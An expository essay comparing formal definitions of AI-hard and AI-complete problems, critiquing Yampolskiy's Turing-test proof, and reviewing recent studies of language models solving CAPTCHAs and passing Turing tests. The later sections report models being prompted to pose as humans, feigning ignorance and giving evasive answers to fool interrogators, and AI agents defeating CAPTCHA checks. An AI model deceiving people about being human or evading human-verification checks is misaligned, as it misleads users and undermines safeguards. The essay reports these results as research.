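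Yampolskiy comments that the definition rests on democratic consensus, so a problem counts as hard if researchers say it is. This is a little unfair, because a single working program overrides the consensus. He also objects that the definition ignores time. It does ignore the time people take, but τ limits the program's running time. Von Ahn and colleagues defend the definition by noting that cryptography rests on consensus as well. They concede that AI problems in this sense, unlike factoring, have no size that can be increased. If factoring numbers of 1,024 binary digits becomes feasible, cryptographers can switch to 2,048.

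The distribution D influences the labels more than S or f does. Suppose a program reads every lightly distorted word and no heavily distorted one. If 90% of the pictures are lightly distorted, its accuracy is 0.9, and the problem is solved for δ = 0.8. If only half are, its accuracy is 0.5 and the problem is unsolved, although S and f are the same. Majumdar (2026) argues similarly in *The Relativity of AGI* that no notion of AGI is independent of the distribution of tasks, and that arbitrarily small changes to that distribution can invalidate a claim that a system has AGI.

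The wording of "solved" is flawed because it requires only that a suitable program exists. For any accuracy δ below 1, some finite set of instances has a total probability of at least δ. A program containing a table of the right answers to those instances therefore exists, even if nobody knows the answers. Under a literal reading, every AI problem is solved for every δ below 1, given a large enough τ. The definition makes sense only if "exists" means that somebody has written the program, a restriction that the word "current" provides in the definition of "hard".

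### A proved reduction between two tasks

Von Ahn and colleagues also proved something that the informal literature on AI-completeness lacked, a reduction from one perceptual task to another. The first task is to look at a distorted image and find the original in a known collection of N images. The second is a test they called MATCHA, which shows two pictures and asks whether one is a distorted copy of the other. They showed that a program that passes MATCHA with probability η, where η is at least a half, can serve as a part in a program that does the first task with probability of at least

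η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)).

The larger program compares the distorted image with each of the N originals and picks at random among those the smaller program accepts as matches.

The guarantee is weak unless the smaller program is almost perfect. With N = 1,000 and η = 0.999, the larger program finds the right original at least a third of the time. With η = 0.99, the guarantee drops to about 5%, because over a thousand comparisons even a small rate of false matches produces enough of them to outnumber the true one. With η = 0.5, the guarantee is 0.05%, which is lower than the chance of picking the right image at random.

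The theorem that von Ahn and colleagues draw from this result cannot be right as printed. Its formula implies that, with 1,000 images, a pass rate of about 0.33 is enough to guarantee finding the right original a third of the time. But, as they point out, a program that ignores the pictures can pass MATCHA half the time. Solving the expression above for the required pass rate gives about 0.999.

Even with that correction, the reduction connects two tasks that both involve matching distorted images, so it does not support the larger idea that vision, language and planning all reduce to one another.

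### How long the label lasts

A problem is "hard" in this sense only as of some date. Von Ahn and colleagues wrote that many AI researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually. They called this a "win-win situation", since either the test keeps programs out or somebody solves a useful problem. Mori and Malik claimed that their program was significant progress in text recognition generally. By 2003, programs were also better than people at a set of logic problems by Mikhail Bongard, which von Ahn and colleagues had used for an earlier test.

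The expiry of a CAPTCHA does little harm to security, because a program that learns to pass it cannot vote in a poll that has already closed. Encryption has to last longer, since a message may need to stay secret for decades. Expiry is much more of a problem for a classification of tasks, as recent results on CAPTCHAs show.

*Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested AI agents, language models that can view a web page and act on it, on a varied set of modern puzzles. People solved 93.3% of them. The best agent, using OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%, and one using the older GPT-4o solved 5.7%. Less than a year later, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, reported that agents using Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle of an older type that involves selecting an animal, and between 80% and 90% of a harder type called Bingo. The two papers' figures are not directly comparable, because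 the first are averages over many types of puzzle and the second are for single types. But a type that agents solve at least 80% of the time is no longer hard at δ = 0.8.

The distorted words of 2003 are no longer a hard problem for AI either. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten families of puzzle, and four of the models scored 100% on text. On uncluttered pages, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0% over all ten families but scored only 55.5% on puzzles that require selecting icons in order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 35.4% over the ten families. Scores fell when the pages contained distracting material, so D matters here too.

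Von Ahn and colleagues' method for keeping a partly broken test in use was to ask for several puzzles in a row. Suppose that every person succeeds 93.3% of the time and the agent 40% of the time, as in *Open CaptchaWorld*, and that the puzzles are independent. If a website sets ten puzzles and requires seven right answers, 99.7% of people pass, but only 5.5% of the agent's attempts do. The number of puzzles needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between people's and programs' success rates, and repetition doesn't help at all where programs do as well as people. If the agent improved to 90%, the gap would shrink from 53.3 points to 3.3, and the number of puzzles would rise by a factor of about 260, which no visitor would tolerate.

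The alternative is to find new puzzles. Liu and colleagues designed 27 new families of puzzles on which people scored close to 100% and agents scored below 10%. This restores a hard problem in von Ahn and colleagues' sense, at least for the models of early 2026. But Liu and colleagues tested the families on models during the design process and kept the ones the models failed. The low scores are partly a result of that selection, so they are weak evidence about what is difficult for machines in general. Machines once couldn't solve the older puzzles either, and they may well learn to solve the new ones.

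### AGI-bound and AGI-hard problems

A label that depends on current programs cannot express the older claim that some tasks need human-level intelligence. Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz (2010) tried to formalise that claim in *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems*, a two-page paper listed among the three-minute position statements in the AGI-10 conference programme. In the abstract, they say that many difficult problems on the way to human-level AI, such as natural language translation, seem to share some property of "hardness", and they propose formal definitions to tell them apart.

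Yampolskiy summarises the framework as a division of all problems into three sectors:

- *Non-AGI-bound* problems are of no interest to AGI researchers.
- *AGI-bound* problems require human-level intelligence to solve.
- *AGI-hard* problems are at least as hard as any AGI-bound problem.

He adds that the paper defines human oracles and the operations that they allow.

In this summary, the first sector depends on what researchers care about, which is an odd basis for a formal class because a researcher may be interested in a task for many reasons. The sector is presumably meant to contain the problems that a system can solve without human-level intelligence, and that is the interpretation used in the comparison of the schemes below.

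The definition of AGI-hard is ambiguous because "any" can mean "at least one" or "every". If it means "at least one", every AGI-bound problem is AGI-hard, since it is at least as hard as itself, so the second sector lies entirely inside the third. If it means "every", which is how complexity theorists use "hard", then among AGI-bound problems only the most difficult are AGI-hard. Those problems belong to both sectors, so the sectors can overlap on either reading.

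"AGI-bound" is the closest of these labels to what people in the 1980s meant by "AI-complete", and the hardest to justify. A human oracle can show that human-level intelligence is enough for a task by doing it. Showing that human-level intelligence is necessary would require ruling out every narrower system that anyone might build. Von Ahn and colleagues avoided a similar commitment, observing that, on a mechanistic view, nobody can prove that a test people pass is beyond every program, because the human brain is such a program. A problem is AGI-bound if no program without human-level intelligence can solve it, but complexity theory has no method for proving that and no definition of such programs.

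### AI-complete, AI-hard and AI-easy

Yampolskiy's scheme does without any claim about what kind of mind a task needs. He starts from the set of AI problems, which are the problems that a human oracle can solve, and defines three classes by reductions:

- A problem C is *AI-complete* if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert any AI problem into C.
- A problem H is *AI-hard* if some AI-complete problem is polynomial-time Turing-reducible to H, so that a program with an oracle for H can solve it in polynomial time.
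- A problem X is *AI-easy* if a program with an oracle for some AI problem can solve X in polynomial time.

The first two definitions don't quite match. "Convert" suggests the stricter kind of reduction, with a single question, while the definition of AI-hard allows the looser Turing kind. For example, a program with an oracle for "does this paragraph make sense?" can solve "is this paragraph nonsense?" by asking about the same paragraph and reversing the answer. The stricter kind of reduction can't reverse the answer, so it would have to rewrite every sensible paragraph as nonsense and every nonsensical one as sense, which is not obviously possible. Yampolskiy speaks of Turing reductions when he applies his definition of AI-complete, so he probably intends the looser reading.

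His definition of AI-easy implies that every problem people can solve is AI-easy, though he does not say so. The oracle can be one for the problem itself, so the program only has to pass it the question and return the answer. This includes every AI-complete problem, so if the Turing test is AI-complete, it is also AI-easy.

An "AI-easy" problem is thus no harder than something people can do, apart from some polynomial-time computation. The term does not mean that the problem is easy for AI or that a narrow system can solve it. The class also contains everything that a computer can do alone in polynomial time, such as multiplying two 400-digit numbers, because the program does not have to consult its oracle. The name follows complexity theory, where every NP-complete problem is "NP-easy".

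AI-hard problems are at least as hard as AI-complete ones, with no upper limit on their difficulty. For example, the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops, is AI-hard if people's answers are computable. Let C be an AI-complete problem with yes-or-no answers, and suppose that some program Q, however slow, gives the same answers to C as people do. To answer a question x, we can write a new program that runs Q on x, stops if the answer is yes, and otherwise loops forever. Writing it takes little time, since it is a copy of Q with x inserted. A halting oracle can determine whether the new program stops, which gives the answer to x. C therefore reduces to the halting problem, which makes the halting problem AI-hard.

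The halting problem is AI-hard but not AI-easy, assuming a program can compute people's answers. Suppose a program could solve the halting problem with an oracle for some human-solvable problem. Replacing the oracle with a program that computes people's answers would leave an ordinary program that solves the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. The even harder problem of deciding which programs stop when they can consult a halting oracle is also AI-hard. The AI-hard class therefore includes everyday human tasks, if any of those are AI-complete, as well as tasks that no machine or person will ever do.

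### When everything becomes AI-complete

Yampolskiy treats all polynomial-time work in his reductions as easy. This has a consequence he does not discuss, which is clearest in tic-tac-toe. Suppose the problem is to decide whether the player to move can avoid losing from a given position. Nine squares that each hold a nought, a cross or nothing have at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, so a short program can store the answer to every one.

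If tic-tac-toe were AI-complete, a polynomial-time algorithm could convert any question that people can answer into a tic-tac-toe position. A program could then look up the answer for that position, so every human-solvable problem would have a polynomial-time program. Conversely, if every human-solvable yes-or-no problem has a polynomial-time program, then tic-tac-toe is AI-complete among those problems, because a reduction can run the program on the question and output a safe position for yes or a lost one for no.

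The same holds for chess, because a standard board has a finite number of positions. Yampolskiy says chess is clearly not AI-complete, because a starting position can encode only a limited amount of information. That reason is good only if at least one human-solvable problem has no polynomial-time program. Otherwise the reduction can solve the problem itself and use the chess board only to record a yes or a no.

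It is doubtful that any such problem exists. Von Ahn and colleagues describe a mechanistic view in which a person is in effect a program. Suppose a computer could simulate a person with at most a polynomial slowdown, and people's thinking time grew at most polynomially with the length of the question. Then every human-solvable problem would have a polynomial-time program, and every one with a yes-or-no answer, including tic-tac-toe, would be AI-complete. Every problem of any kind would also be AI-hard, because a program could solve an AI-complete problem without querying its oracle.

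Yampolskiy's diagram of his classes includes a case in which AI problems and AI-complete problems are the same set, but he does not link it to the prospect of human-level machines. Similarly, in complexity theory, if P equaled NP, nearly every problem in P would be NP-complete, though few complexity theorists expect that. By contrast, anyone who expects human-level AI to run efficiently on ordinary computers should also expect Yampolskiy's classes to merge.

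"Polynomial" is a very coarse measure for this purpose because the theory measures only running time. A program that imitates a person may run in polynomial time and still take decades to invent.

### Three tasks compared

Formal classes contain whole families of questions, so the task of translating a single novel does not belong to any of them. In the comparison below, the translation problem is to turn any English novel into French that a competent reader would accept. The tic-tac-toe problem is the one described above, and the halting problem covers all programs. None of the three papers classifies all three tasks, so the entries are based on the published definitions.

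| Task | Solved or hard (2003) | AGI-bound or AGI-hard (2010) | AI-easy, AI-complete or AI-hard (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Solved | Non-AGI-bound | AI-easy; AI-complete only if polynomial-time programs can do all that people can |
| Translating a novel | No verdict until someone defines the correct answers | Apparently AGI-bound; AGI-hard unclear | AI-easy with HumanBest as the oracle; AI-complete suspected but unproved |
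| Halting problem | Depends on the distribution and the accuracy | AGI-hard if human-level intelligence is computable | AI-hard and not AI-easy, if people's answers are computable and an AI-complete problem exists |

The schemes come closest to agreeing on tic-tac-toe, with the reservation that Yampolskiy's definitions cannot exclude it from the AI-complete problems.

Translation is hard to fit into von Ahn and colleagues' definition because their answer function f gives only one correct answer for each instance. No two translators would produce the same French text of a whole novel word for word. If f returned one official translation, nobody would match it, and the task would fail the condition that some people can do it. Von Ahn and colleagues say that a more complex definition could replace their triple, so f could accept many translations, but somebody would have to decide which ones,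 and that takes much of a translator's skill.

Demasi and colleagues treat translation as the standard example of a difficult problem, and it is the only example in their abstract. Yampolskiy only suspects that it is AI-complete. A proof would have to show how to turn any question that people can answer into a passage whose correct translation reveals the answer. This is possible for some questions, such as what was too narrow in the sentence "The piano would not go through the door because it was too narrow." In French, "piano" is masculine and "door" is feminine, so choosing the right word for "it" requires knowing that the door was too narrow. It is much less clear how to do this for a question about contract law. If a character in the passage asks the question, a good translation repeats it in French without answering it.

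The taxonomies differ most sharply on the halting problem. Yampolskiy's classes require a method that is right on every instance, and no program can solve the halting problem by that standard. Von Ahn and colleagues require only a certain accuracy on instances drawn from D. Suppose 95% of the programs in the sample contain no loops or other repetition, so they are bound to stop. A program that always answers "stops" is then right at least 95% of the time, and people can match it. For δ = 0.9, this version of the halting problem is therefore a solved AI problem. Both verdicts are correct, because the first concerns the worst case and the second a particular sample.

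New evidence also affects the labels in different ways. Reading distorted text was correctly called "hard" in 2003, but the label stopped being true when agents learned to do it. If a narrow system translated novels as well as people do, it would show that translation had never been AGI-bound. Yampolskiy's classes depend on what people can do, not on which programs exist. If someone gains an ability that no human had before, HumanBest gains it too, and the set of AI problems grows. A problem that was AI-complete stops being AI-complete if a new problem in the set does not reduce to it.

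Yampolskiy's definitions also don't guarantee that any AI-complete problem exists. If there is no human-solvable problem to which all the others reduce, the AI-complete class is empty. The AI-hard class would then be empty too, because its definition refers to an AI-complete problem, and even the halting problem would not belong to it. Yampolskiy therefore needed at least one example of an AI-complete problem, and he chose the Turing test.

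## Does the proof that the Turing test is AI-complete hold?

Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine that both claim to be human, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell them apart. The test is a natural candidate for a first AI-complete problem because the interrogator may ask about anything.

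Yampolskiy's proof has to show that people can solve the Turing test and that every other human-solvable problem reduces to it. He says that people can trivially solve it, because the test measures whether a performance is human-like and human oracles by definition perform at a human level. For the reduction, he takes any problem that a human oracle can solve and represents the question and its answer as two strings of symbols. The interrogator asks the first string in the test and expects the second as the reply. Copying a string takes very little time, so the reduction is polynomial.

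He adds that a complete Turing test could in theory consist of one question for each human-solvable problem. That would be a poor test, because a machine could memorise one answer for each problem. Yampolskiy (2013) claimed the same proof in a book chapter, *Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness*.

### From conversation to speech

Taking the Turing test as AI-complete, Yampolskiy can prove that another human-solvable problem is also AI-complete by reducing the test to it. His rule of thumb is to ask whether every question from the test could be encoded as an instance of the new problem, and whether a solution to that instance would serve as a reply.

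He begins with question answering. If the interrogator writes "My train was late again", a program can turn this into the question "What would a person reply to 'My train was late again'?" and send back the answer. He notes that the questions must be able to include information from earlier in the conversation. Otherwise, he says, machines could already solve question answering, and he cites IBM's Watson, which did remarkably well against human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

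This caveat is mistaken, because a question can be any length. A question that includes the whole conversation so far, ending with the interrogator's latest remark, is a stand-alone question. A machine that could answer every stand-alone question as well as a person could therefore also hold a conversation. Watson could answer quiz clues, which are a small and unusual subset of stand-alone questions.

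The next reduction is from question answering to speech understanding. Text-to-speech software reads the question aloud, and the speech system answers it. Yampolskiy reports that Shahaf and Amir had already proposed a similar conversion from language understanding to speech understanding. The reduction works only if the speech system is already a question-answering system that accepts spoken input. A system that only transcribes speech, even perfectly, would return the words "What is the capital of Peru?" and not "Lima".

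Yampolskiy treats programming separately, defining it as turning a description in ordinary language into source code that meets all the stated and unstated requirements. The reduction turns each remark from the interrogator into an assignment to write a program whose response is "indistinguishable from a statement provided by an average human". The program may simply print a suitable reply, but whoever writes it has to know what a suitable reply is. The Turing test therefore reduces to programming, which makes programming AI-hard. He says programming is not AI-complete, because people cannot do every programming assignment. His example of one they were not known to be able to do is "Write a program to pass Turing Test".

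All of these results depend on the claim that every human-solvable problem reduces to the Turing test.

### A human-like answer need not be correct

The reduction assumes that a machine can pass only by giving the expected answer. But the interrogator is trying to find the human, and people give many different answers. Suppose the interrogator asks how much energy it takes to remove the electron from a hydrogen atom. A physicist would say 13.6 electronvolts, but most people would say they had no idea. A machine could say the same without revealing that it is a machine. But a reduction has to return the answer to the original problem, and a program using the machine to solve the physics problem would not get one.

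How much this weakens the proof depends on which people set the standard, and Yampolskiy does not say which of his two oracles the proof uses. If it uses HumanAverage, the oracle that gives the average human answer, the hydrogen question is not human-solvable, so the reduction does not have to cover it. The difficulty remains for problems that most people can solve but many cannot. If 70% of people can solve a puzzle, HumanAverage solves it, but a machine that fails looks like one of the other 30%. A wrong answer exposes the machine only if almost everyone would answer correctly.

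If the oracle is HumanBest, which can do whatever any person can do, the expected answer is always correct, so the reduction works. But the test is then no longer Turing's, because every real person would fail it. In an ordinary Turing test, a judge would soon recognize a machine that gave HumanBest's answers, because it would know far more than any individual, so it would have to hide most of its abilities to pass.

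The proof also fails if HumanBest determines which problems count while ordinary people set the standard in the test, because the test then leaves out every problem that requires an expert. Most readers would probably interpret the proof this way.

The easiest way to repair the proof is to drop the requirement that the machine pass as human and instead require it to give the answer that the chosen oracle would give. The reduction is then valid, but it proves that replacing the human oracle is AI-complete, not that passing the Turing test is.

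### A table of every conversation

Even the repaired proof has a problem, because people can answer only finitely many questions. Someone who read 200 words a minute, 16 hours a day, for 50 years would read about 3.5 billion words. A team could read more, but still a limited amount. Since there are finitely many strings of any given length, a finite table could hold the human answer to every question that people can read.

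A program containing that table would answer within a fixed number of steps. Under the theory, every human-solvable problem would then be as easy as tic-tac-toe, and a reduction between two tasks would no longer be evidence of how they are related.

The philosopher Ned Block used a similar table in 1981 to argue that passing the Turing test is not sufficient for intelligence. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) describes it as a machine that stores a sensible reply from Block's fictional Aunt Bertha for every possible point in every possible conversation of up to an hour. The machine would pass any test of that length, but it would only be relaying her intelligence, much as a telephone does.

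Shieber replies that no such machine could exist because the table would be too large. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each additional character roughly doubles the number of possible conversations. A table for conversations of about 670 characters, which is about 140 words or less than a minute of speech, would need on the order of 10²⁰⁰ entries. To estimate how much the universe could store, he imagines one bit in every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale at which physicists expect space to break down. This gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰.

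The argument does not depend much on the universe's exact storage capacity. A later estimate puts that capacity at about 10¹²⁰ bits, which lowers the limit to about 400 characters. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise to only 4,000 characters, or about four minutes of speech. So a machine that can handle any five-minute conversation must be doing something other than looking up memorised replies.

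*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) sets three further conditions for this debate. The table has to cover every conversation, it can't depend on vaguely imagined tricks, and its responses can't come from sentient beings who acted them out. The last condition excludes a table that required somebody like Aunt Bertha to live through all those conversations.

These replies support using the Turing test as evidence about real machines, but they don't answer the objection to the polynomial-time reductions. The definition of polynomial time doesn't limit the size of the program or require that anybody be able to build it, so a table larger than the universe still counts.

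One way to restore the theory is to imagine people who can answer questions of unlimited length. Human-solvable problems would then be infinite families again, but only imaginary people could solve them. The other way is to limit the program's size as well as its running time, as Shieber in effect does, so that a reduction has to be small enough to write down. This seems better to me because it excludes the table while keeping real people as the standard, but Yampolskiy's definitions don't limit program size.

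### How much fits on a chessboard

Yampolskiy excludes chess from the AI-complete problems because a starting position can hold only limited information. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements, or about 2 × 10⁷¹. A position therefore holds less than 240 bits, about as much information as two or three English sentences.

A person who reads 3.5 billion words takes in about 17 billion bits. This is far more than a chess position holds, but it is still a fixed limit, and complexity theory treats all fixed limits alike. If limited input rules out chess as AI-complete, it also rules out conversation with people, who can read only so much in a lifetime. If we instead imagine people who can read forever, we should also allow chessboards of any size, whose positions can hold as much information as we like.

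The other half of his rule of thumb gives a better reason for doubting that chess is AI-complete. It requires that the solution to the chess problem also answer the original question. Nobody knows a general way to arrange the pieces so that the best move reveals whether a contract is valid without first working out the answer. This is good evidence, but not proof, that no practical reduction exists.

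### Complete by construction

The strongest defence of the proof is that complexity theory has problems that are complete for equally simple reasons. One is to decide, given a checking program, an input and a time limit, whether any piece of evidence would make the program accept within that limit. Every problem in NP has a checking program by definition, so it can be reduced to this one by supplying that program and a suitable time limit along with the input. This completeness proof is only a few lines long, and it is uncontroversial.

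The Turing test, once repaired, has the same role in Yampolskiy's theory. A device that correctly answered any question people can answer would solve every human-solvable problem, because people could ask it to. The repaired version also fills the gaps in Shapiro's argument about natural language, since it limits "every problem" to problems people can solve and requires the device to answer questions as well as understand them.

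However, Turing's interrogator only types, while HumanBest can also describe photographs. The test in the proof therefore has to carry more than text, so it needs the same conversion of inputs that Yampolskiy allows for his oracles.

But we learn little about any particular task from a problem that is complete because it accepts every question. We can't conclude anything about the travelling salesman problem from the problem about checking programs alone. Cook and Levin showed that logical formulas can describe what any checking program does, even though the formulas don't refer to programs. To prove that translation or vision is AI-complete, we would need a similar way to encode any question as a passage or a picture and recover the answer from the result.

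At every step of Yampolskiy's chain of reductions, the system receives the question itself and has to answer it. The question is first part of a conversation, then a separate question, then a recording, and in the programming branch part of an assignment. A reduction to one of the other tasks he lists as probably AI-complete, such as commonsense planning or word-sense disambiguation (deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses), would be informative because the task doesn't obviously include answering questions. The proof therefore holds for a universal question-answerer, but it gives almost no support to the older claim that particular tasks require general intelligence.

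### Machines that pass

Language models have since passed the ordinary Turing test. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first released in 2025) reports an experiment with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

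The study tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B with two different prompts. The minimal prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The baselines were GPT-4o with the minimal prompt and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check whether interrogators could spot a weak imitation. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator judged the machine to be the human.

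| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, the rate that guessing would produce. With the persona, both models passed in both groups. GPT-4.5's win rate was significantly above 50%, so interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the actual human.

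This result creates a problem for the supposedly trivial part of Yampolskiy's proof, that people can pass the test. The people who competed against GPT-4.5 with the persona won only 27% of their games, about as few as ELIZA won against people, so they failed by a 50% standard. People are certain to pass only if the test counts every human as passing, regardless of what the interrogator decides.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants from Prolific and 396 games of 15 minutes each. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had deprecated. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. LLaMa and ELIZA had each scored about ten points higher in the five-minute games on Prolific. The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little,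 but not enough to make them reliable.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to fail in Finnish because its training data contain much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They had the model, ChatGPT 5.2, write its own persona prompt. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author in 23 exchanges and were right in only two.

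The Finnish sample has only 36 verdicts, so the usual margin of error is wide enough that such judges might really be right about two times in three. Counting "not significantly different from guessing" as a pass also makes the test easier to pass in small experiments. GPT-4.5 scored above 50% in both American groups, which is much stronger evidence.

Some discussions of the Turing test use a different threshold, taken from Turing's prediction that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast for about the year 2000, not the criterion for passing. It also describes an earlier experiment in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a single partner and recognised the bots only 60% of the time, so those bots would already have passed by the 70% threshold.

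### What a short test leaves out

In Jones and Bergen's results, win rates do not rise with the ability to solve problems, although they should if passing the test amounted to solving every human-solvable problem. The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% without changing what the model knew. Interrogators judged GPT-4o and ELIZA to be human about equally often, even though GPT-4o can answer a huge range of questions that ELIZA cannot.

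Ignorance can even help a machine pass the test, and the proof doesn't cover this way of passing. Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, and one interrogator explained that the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". In UC San Diego's press release *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a human would. The prompt for the model that passed in the Finnish experiment instructed it to seem like an ordinary person, not an intelligent or helpful one, and permitted it to forget details and give evasive answers.

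The choice of questions also limits what a pass can show. Shieber argues that repeated Turing tests can establish a general ability, in the way that throwing darts at random can reveal how much of a dartboard is red. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to less than half of all possible lines of questioning. Its chance of responding sensibly to at least 75% of k lines chosen at random is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1 in 140 million for 300. (He gives 1 in 10¹⁰ for 300, which doesn't follow from his formula, but the chance is tiny either way.)

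This works only if the questions are a random sample from the whole range, and interrogators don't choose questions that way. They made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's games and asked about opinions, feelings and experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A machine that gave itself away whenever its knowledge or reasoning was tested, and left the interrogator to guess at random in all other games, would win 0.88 × 50% = 44% of the time. Over the 108 games that LLaMa with the persona played against the undergraduates, 44% is not significantly below 50%, so the machine would have passed.

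This shows that a pass depends little on the ability to answer questions about knowledge and reasoning when interrogators seldom test it. It does not describe how the actual models passed, since they can answer many such questions.

Even an ideal random sample of conversations would not be enough for the proof. Shieber's method shows that a machine can handle some percentage of all conversations, but a reduction requires correct answers to every question in the problem being reduced. A machine could handle far more than half of all conversations and still be unable to do any mathematics.

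Time is also a limit. The test in the proof has to cover any problem that people can solve, even those that take months. In a five-minute chat, a person would decline to solve such a problem, so a machine could decline too. More time doesn't necessarily mean more questions. The Finnish games lasted at least half an hour, but the judges asked an average of only about five questions each.

Passing the test in these experiments is therefore good evidence that a model can imitate a person in casual conversation, but weak evidence that it could pass the unlimited test, in which an interrogator could set any problem a human can solve and wait for the answer.

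### The program that passes

Yampolskiy gave writing a program that passes the Turing test as an example of an assignment that people were not known to be able to do. People have now done it for short tests with ordinary interrogators. Engineers built the models, and Jones and Bergen wrote the persona prompt.

It is less clear whether this makes the assignment human-solvable in his sense. Large teams did the work, and "the union of all human minds" may or may not include teams. A language model also gets its abilities from training, which takes an enormous amount of computation, while his oracle is allowed to use computers only to convert inputs and outputs. The oracle could perhaps write the training code but could not run it. Nobody has shown that they can write a program that passes the unlimited test.

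His conclusion depends little on the example. If the Turing test is AI-complete and reduces to programming, then programming is AI-hard whether or not people can do every programming assignment. The example is needed only to show that programming is not AI-complete, and it was weak support for that, because people may be able to do an assignment even if nobody knows that they can. A better example would be writing a program that factors any 400-digit number within a minute on an ordinary computer. Nobody knows how to do that, and it has nothing to do with imitating people.

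His example would also stop working if AI research succeeded, because once somebody writes a program that passes the unlimited test, a person has done the assignment.

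## What happened to tasks once thought to need general intelligence?

Yampolskiy's proof gives little evidence about whether translation or vision requires general intelligence. The best remaining evidence is what happened when people built machines to do such tasks. Machines now do most of the tasks that Shapiro and Yampolskiy listed, at least in some form. That could mean the tasks never required general intelligence, that machines have solved only easier versions of them, or that the machines have become more general.

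Some of the "AI-complete" labels had little research behind them. Yampolskiy's 2012 list of problems that are probably AI-complete cites a source wherever someone had already published the conjecture, and the source for machine translation is an online encyclopedia. The list also includes dreaming, foreign policy, keeping medical vocabularies up to date, and judging a Turing test. An AI-complete problem has to be solvable by humans, and judging a Turing test may no longer be, because interrogators now so often mistake a machine for a person.

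### Speech, images and translation

By 2017, programs could transcribe speech nearly as accurately as people. Transcription tests count the words a program gets wrong, but they don't measure whether it can answer a spoken question, which Yampolskiy's reduction requires. Success at transcription therefore doesn't settle whether speech understanding is AI-complete.

The best-known early success with images came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. Each system had five guesses to name the object in a photograph. Groppe and Jain (2024), in *The Way Forward with AI-Complete Problems*, report that all five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.3% for the runner-up. But naming an object is a much narrower task than the "interpreting" Shapiro had in mind.

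Models have learned to read the distorted words in CAPTCHAs but still fail at some newer visual puzzles, so skill at one visual task can reveal little about skill at another. Reading distorted words also does not require a general system. Kristina Šekrst's *AI-Completeness* (2020) describes a specialised program from 2018 that read the CAPTCHAs of several websites with 100% accuracy, taking about a twentieth of a second for each on an ordinary computer.

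Translation is now one of many tasks that general language models do. A test can compare a machine's translation of a passage with a professional's, but a short passage doesn't show whether the machine could keep a character's voice consistent through a whole novel.

Translation requires some word-sense disambiguation. A program translating "The fisherman sat on the bank" into French has to choose between *rive*, a riverbank, and *banque*, a financial bank. In tests of disambiguation alone, the program usually chooses from a dictionary's list of senses. These tests don't assess whether the dictionary has divided the senses sensibly, and people often disagree about fine distinctions.

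### A test of common sense

Commonsense reasoning has the clearest record, because researchers designed a test to require it, explained in advance why solving the test should take common sense, and later published an account of what went wrong.

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010. It is named after Terry Winograd, whose work on language understanding in the early 1970s included the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Most people take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers apparently rely on what they know about councils, demonstrations and reasons for refusing permits.

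A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. To work this out from first principles, a reader has to know that an object must be smaller than its container to fit inside.

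The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so any rule that ignores the word that changes does no better on average than guessing. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun is right for one sentence of each pair and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average.

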